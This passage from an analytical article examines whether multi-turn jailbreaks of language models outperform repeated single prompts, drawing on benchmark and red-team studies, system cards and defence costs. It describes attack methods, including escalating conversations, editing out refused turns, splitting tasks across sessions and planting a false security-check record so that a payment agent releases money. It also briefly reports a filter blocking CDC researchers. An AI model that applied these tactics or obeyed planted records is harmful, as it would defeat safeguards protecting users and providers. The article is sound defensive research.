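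An agent that treats its conversation as a record of what it has already checked can be misled by a false entry in that record. A test that repeated only the final payment request would have missed this weakness almost completely, no matter how many times it was run.

### Does success rise with the number of turns?

If the effect of context builds up gradually, longer conversations should succeed more often. *MultiBreak* reports that the advantage of conversations over single messages grows from two turns to six. Its attacker model writes all the messages in advance, so it can't adapt them to the target's replies during the test. But the way the benchmark selects its conversations makes the comparison hard to trust.

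The researchers generated conversations of random lengths and kept only those that succeeded in at least 75% of their checks, across four target models and several judges. They describe no similar filter for the single messages from ADV-LLM. Suppose half of all generated conversations succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and single messages have the same mix. The conversations that pass the filter would then have a success rate of 90%, compared with 50% for the unfiltered single messages, even though the two formats are equally effective.

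The selection may also affect the trend with conversation length. The paper describes the groups by how many turns a successful jailbreak required. If this means that shorter conversations had failed on those requests, the longer groups contain harder requests, on which single messages would succeed less often anyway. Selection probably also inflates the largest reported gain, 44.8 points, because it comes from the five categories of harm where single messages had the lowest success rates, and some of those rates were probably low by chance.

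A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids the success filter. The researchers took 50 new requests from another source and had their trained models turn them into conversations. The table compares these conversations with the original requests sent as single messages.

| Target | Original request, one message | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
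| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Without the filter, conversations of two to six turns gain between 3 and 13 points over a single message, and longer conversations add nothing consistent. On Llama, the longer ones do 6 points worse than the shorter ones. With only 50 requests, the single-message rates alone have margins of error of about 8 to 10 points, so only the Llama gain, from 8% to 20.8%, stands out at all. That gain is over one plain request, and four plain requests with an 8% success rate each could break up to 28% of the set. *MultiBreak*'s unfiltered results therefore give no clear evidence that context builds up over many turns or that its conversations beat resampling.

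### One request after different histories

The most direct test changes only the conversation before the final request and repeats each combination. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did this with nine commercial models. Door-in-the-face is a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less. Jordan wrote 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. These are much milder than the requests in jailbreak tests, but models often refuse them.

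Each model received every question ten times on its own, ten times after a harmless question on the same topic, and ten times after a more extreme version of the question, meant to provoke a refusal. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it complied. A question with an earlier exchange takes two calls to the target, so the last column gives the highest compliance rate that two independent direct questions could reach, calculated from the earlier formula.

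| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme version | Upper limit for two direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 13% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 36% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 71% |
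| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 26% |

The earlier conversation affected compliance in this test, but the direction depended on the model. On Opus 5, including the extreme version earlier in the conversation raised compliance with the milder question by 36.5 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same exchange lowered it by 23 points. The direction didn't follow model size. Four of the five Anthropic models became more compliant, while Haiku 4.5 and the largest OpenAI and Google models tested became less compliant.

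On Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, the two-turn exchange's success rate was 16 and 20 points above the highest rate that asking the same question directly twice could have reached, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. An earlier exchange therefore helped more than an extra try on these two models. On Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single direct question succeeded more often than the two-turn exchange.

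The harmless opening lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. This counts against the idea that a friendly start wears a model down. An attack that escalates gradually begins with innocuous questions, and if they have the same effect on harmful requests, its later turns must first make up for the loss. The result also shows why the comparison should be with a direct request. Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 13.8% after the extreme version, and 0.3% after the harmless question. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that the extreme version raised compliance, when it was lower than for a direct request.

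Jordan also ran a version in which the model first refused an extreme question on an unrelated topic. Compliance was lower than after the related question on all nine models, so the effect of an earlier refusal depends on its topic. Jordan cites an estimate from multilingual red-teaming in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. That gap may largely reflect differences in the requests, because those refused at once were probably harder. Jordan's design avoids this problem by using the same questions after every history.

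The gain did not extend to a broader set of requests. Jordan repeated the experiment on six models, using prompts from public safety tests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often than when asked directly. Jordan's explanation is that these prompts usually ask for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the 60 questions ask only for an opinion. Most jailbreak requests also ask for usable material, so the gains on the Opus models may not apply to them.

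## How should published multi-turn test results be read?

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story in July about a test by Cisco, a networking and security company. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and the headline put success rates as high as 88%. That figure is probably not the share of conversations about biological weapons that succeeded on the weakest of those chatbots, although most readers would take it that way.

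Cisco does not appear to have published a separate report on the biological-weapons test. The figure matches one from a broader Cisco study from May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models and measured a multi-turn success rate of 88.30% on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. That model is not one of the three chatbots in the story, and the rate covers every type of harm in the test. The highest rates for the three companies in the story were 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 16.20% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The May study couldn't give a reliable biological-weapons rate for any single model, because most categories of harm had only five attacks per model.

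The July story therefore supports only the claim that Cisco's researchers got such information from each of the three chatbots at least once. That is already a problem for a developer. But without a report from Cisco, outsiders cannot check how many conversations the researchers ran, how often they retried, who judged the replies or how strictly, or whether five separate messages would have worked as well.

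### What Cisco's two rates compare

The May study is easier to check against the reporting list in the experiments section because Conley and Chang describe much of their method.

| Item | *Proprietary Problems* |
|---|---|
| Single messages | 2,006 per model, each scored once |
| Conversations | 1,456 in total, about 97 per model |
| Multi-turn attacks | 6,986 in total, about 4.8 per conversation |
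| Turn limit and retries | Not stated |
| Scoring | Share of attacks that existing records mark as successful |
| Judge | Not described |
| Repeated single messages | None |

Conley and Chang don't make clear what counts as one attack. They describe a multi-turn attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which suggests a whole conversation, but each conversation contains almost five attacks. If an attack is a series of turns, it had several chances to succeed. If it is a single message, the published figure is a rate per message, and the rate for whole conversations would be higher.

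Under the first reading, we can ask how many independent single messages would match the multi-turn rate. We calculated the last two columns of the table with the formula for equally hard requests, which gives the most that repetition could achieve.

| Model | One message | Multi-turn | Upper limit, five messages | Upper limit, ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 10% | 20% |
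| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 63% | 86% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 88% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 75% | 94% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Repetition alone would be unlikely to explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro if each attack used five target calls, but with ten it could in principle explain every row, to within half a point for GPT-5.4. How to read the comparison therefore depends on the number of calls per attack, which Conley and Chang do not give.

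Even that calculation assumes that both tests used equally hard requests, and the results for Amazon's Nova models make this doubtful. Nova Lite's jailbreak success rate was 35 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, and the rates for two other Nova models were 34 and 26 points lower. Extra tries can't lower a success rate, so the tests must differ in some other way. The single messages may have used more effective disguises or easier requests, or the earlier turns may have made the Nova models more likely to refuse. Conley and Chang pair the two rates by model, not by request, and they describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal.

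The study is more informative about differences between models under the same multi-turn test. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Conley and Chang's method gives each multi-turn rate a margin of error of at most about ±5 points, assuming the roughly 466 attacks on each model are independent. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be twice as large, but the difference between the Grok rates would still exceed it.

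Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose multi-turn and single-turn success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which flags eight of the 15 models. The size of the gap depends on how many turns the tester allows, so the same model could be flagged in one laboratory and not in another. The rule would work better if the single-turn test made as many calls to the target model as the multi-turn test.

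An earlier Cisco comparison has the same weakness. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that anyone can download. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). The chance that an attack succeeds in at least one of N independent replies is at most N times its chance in a single reply. Repetition alone would therefore need at least two replies to explain a twofold gain and at least ten to explain a tenfold gain, so the ratio means little until we know how many replies were behind it.

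The choice of single message for comparison matters just as much. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), which tested the model on its release day, reports a success rate of 4.3% for the baseline, 61.0% for a single-turn jailbreak strategy and 78.5% for a multi-turn one. The multi-turn advantage is therefore 74 points over the baseline but only 17.5 over the single-turn strategy. A second independent try at 61% could raise the single-turn rate to as much as 85%. Conley and Chang's multi-turn rate for the same model was 23.50%, less than a third of Promptfoo's, so neither rate is a fixed property of GPT-5.2.

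Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the May findings are meant to inform Cisco's AI Defense product, and quotes Conley and Chang as saying that the security perimeter has to move outside the model. They may well be right, but the single-turn and multi-turn rates alone don't establish it.

### Multi-turn tests in system cards

Developers publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Multi-turn testing is now common in these cards, though not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also has a multi-turn section. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, has only a general entry for jailbreaks in its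 contents list.

The claims in these documents are mostly comparisons between models. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. If both models faced the same attacks with the same budgets, this comparison is evidence of progress, but we can't infer from it whether the longer attacks succeed more often than repeated single messages on either model.

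Such a claim also goes out of date quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the two GPT-6.2 models and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before release. The September result for GPT-6 Astra is therefore not a reliable guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra resists jailbreaks in conversation.

In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports about the same multi-turn performance as for Mythos 5, but somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than from other recent Claude models. If multi-turn attacks succeeded only because they allow more tries, we would expect both results to worsen together. This is weak evidence against the resampling explanation because the single-turn difference was small and the two tests may use different kinds of request.

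Comparing scores from different system cards is risky because the tests can change between them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. A developer who changes a test has to run the older model on the new version too, or the newer model may seem weaker only because its test was harder.

A card may also describe a model in a form the public never uses. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through Anthropic's developer interface without a system prompt. For the newest release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. A jailbreak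 rate measured on one therefore can't be taken as the rate for the other.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much results can depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. An early version of the model rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were off, but all versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only with the full safeguards would have missed the early model's weakness, and testing only without the filters would have overstated what a user could get.

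### What the attacker runs short of

Matching target calls is the right way to test the resampling explanation, but a real attacker may run out of something else first.

Money rarely limits short attacks. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With 50-token messages and 250-token replies, ten new chats cost about 10 cents, and a ten-turn conversation costs about 21 cents because each turn's input includes the conversation so far. Even a thousand new chats would cost only about $10. Hidden reasoning and the attacker's own model would add to these costs.

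Separate chats are faster than a conversation because an attacker can send a hundred independent messages at once, while each turn of a conversation has to wait for the previous reply. Single messages that are adapted to earlier replies also have to wait, so an attacker in a hurry has to do without that feedback as well as the context a conversation builds up.

Detection can reverse the comparison between multi-turn attacks and repeated single-turn attempts. Suppose the bookshop closes a customer's account after three direct questions about the murderer. The question works 5% of the time in a new chat and 15% of the time at the end of a ten-turn conversation about the plot, and the first nine turns of that conversation attract no attention.

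| What the customer has | New chats | Ten-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 target calls and no account limit | 79% | 39% |
| One account, closed after three direct questions | 14% | 39% |

A customer who wants help with a burglary does better with 30 single-turn chats if she is limited to 30 calls, but with three multi-turn conversations if she is limited to one account. A paper that gave both methods the same number of target calls would correctly report that resampling wins, but that result wouldn't apply to her if she had only one account. If she can register more accounts, she needs five to have a better than even chance of success by asking directly, and two if she uses conversations.

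All of this depends on how the shop monitors chats. If it counts direct questions separately in each chat, a customer who opens a new chat for every question never reaches three, so the account limit has no effect. If its monitor reads whole conversations and recognises the build-up, it can flag the nine turns that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the conversation loses its advantage over repeated direct questions.

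Providers have some means of linking sessions. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. That would at least make it possible to compare sessions across a month. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which breaks the assumption that tries are independent. If a user is flagged after three failures and the chance of success per try then drops from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 20% instead of 40%. A laboratory test that starts every attempt with a clean account would miss this difference.

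Real attackers also split a malicious task across separate sessions, which neither resampling nor a long conversation captures. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes prompt logs in which Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found attackers using each session for a different part of the task instead of repeating one request until it worked. A success rate per request, by either method, therefore doesn't measure the risk very well.

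### Defences under each explanation

If the number of attempts matters most, a developer can lower the chance of success on each attempt or limit how many attempts an attacker gets. In the earlier example with many very hard requests, 100 attempts per request succeeded on 74% of them. Halving the chance of success on each attempt has about the same effect as halving the number of attempts, and would only lower that figure to about 66%. A limit of ten attempts would lower it to 41%, but the limit has to apply across chats and, ideally, accounts. Crude repetition should be fairly easy to spot once a provider links chats, since hundreds of nearly identical requests from one user are unlike ordinary use.

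The same arithmetic applies to filters. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of tries got through at random, the chance that at least one of 100 tries gets through would be 63%. But if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a blocked message doesn't help, so the risk depends on how much the attacker can vary the message. A message that passes the filter must also get the model to comply.

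Stricter filters also block legitimate users. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company changed its filters in August so that biology questions would switch users to a weaker model about 85% less often. A provider that can limit repeated attempts doesn't have to rely as much on making each reply safe.

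If feedback matters most, the provider needs a record of refusals that the attacker can't edit. Through a typical developer interface, the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so an attacker can leave out refused exchanges, as R³ does.

Giving that record to a separate monitor may be safer than putting the refusals back into the model's context, since an earlier refusal made some of the Claude models in Jordan's experiment more compliant. Attackers would also learn less from shorter, more uniform refusals, but so would honest users who want to know what they did wrong.

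If context matters most, the filter has to evaluate the whole conversation, which takes more computation. For ten turns of 300 tokens each, a filter that checks only the latest exchange processes 3,000 tokens, while one that rechecks the whole conversation at every turn processes 16,500, unless it stores its earlier computation. Even with the full text, a filter may miss attacks. When Ha and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 complete human jailbreak conversations, it let about two-thirds of them through. It is also unclear whether cutting conversations short would help, since the failed attacks that Wei and colleagues continued did better with less history.

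Some attacks on agents can be stopped outside the conversation. The payment attacks in Uchibeke's study worked because the agent accepted a false record of a completed security check. If the software looks up the check in the bank's own system before releasing money, it no longer matters how convincing the false record is or how many turns the attacker took to plant it.
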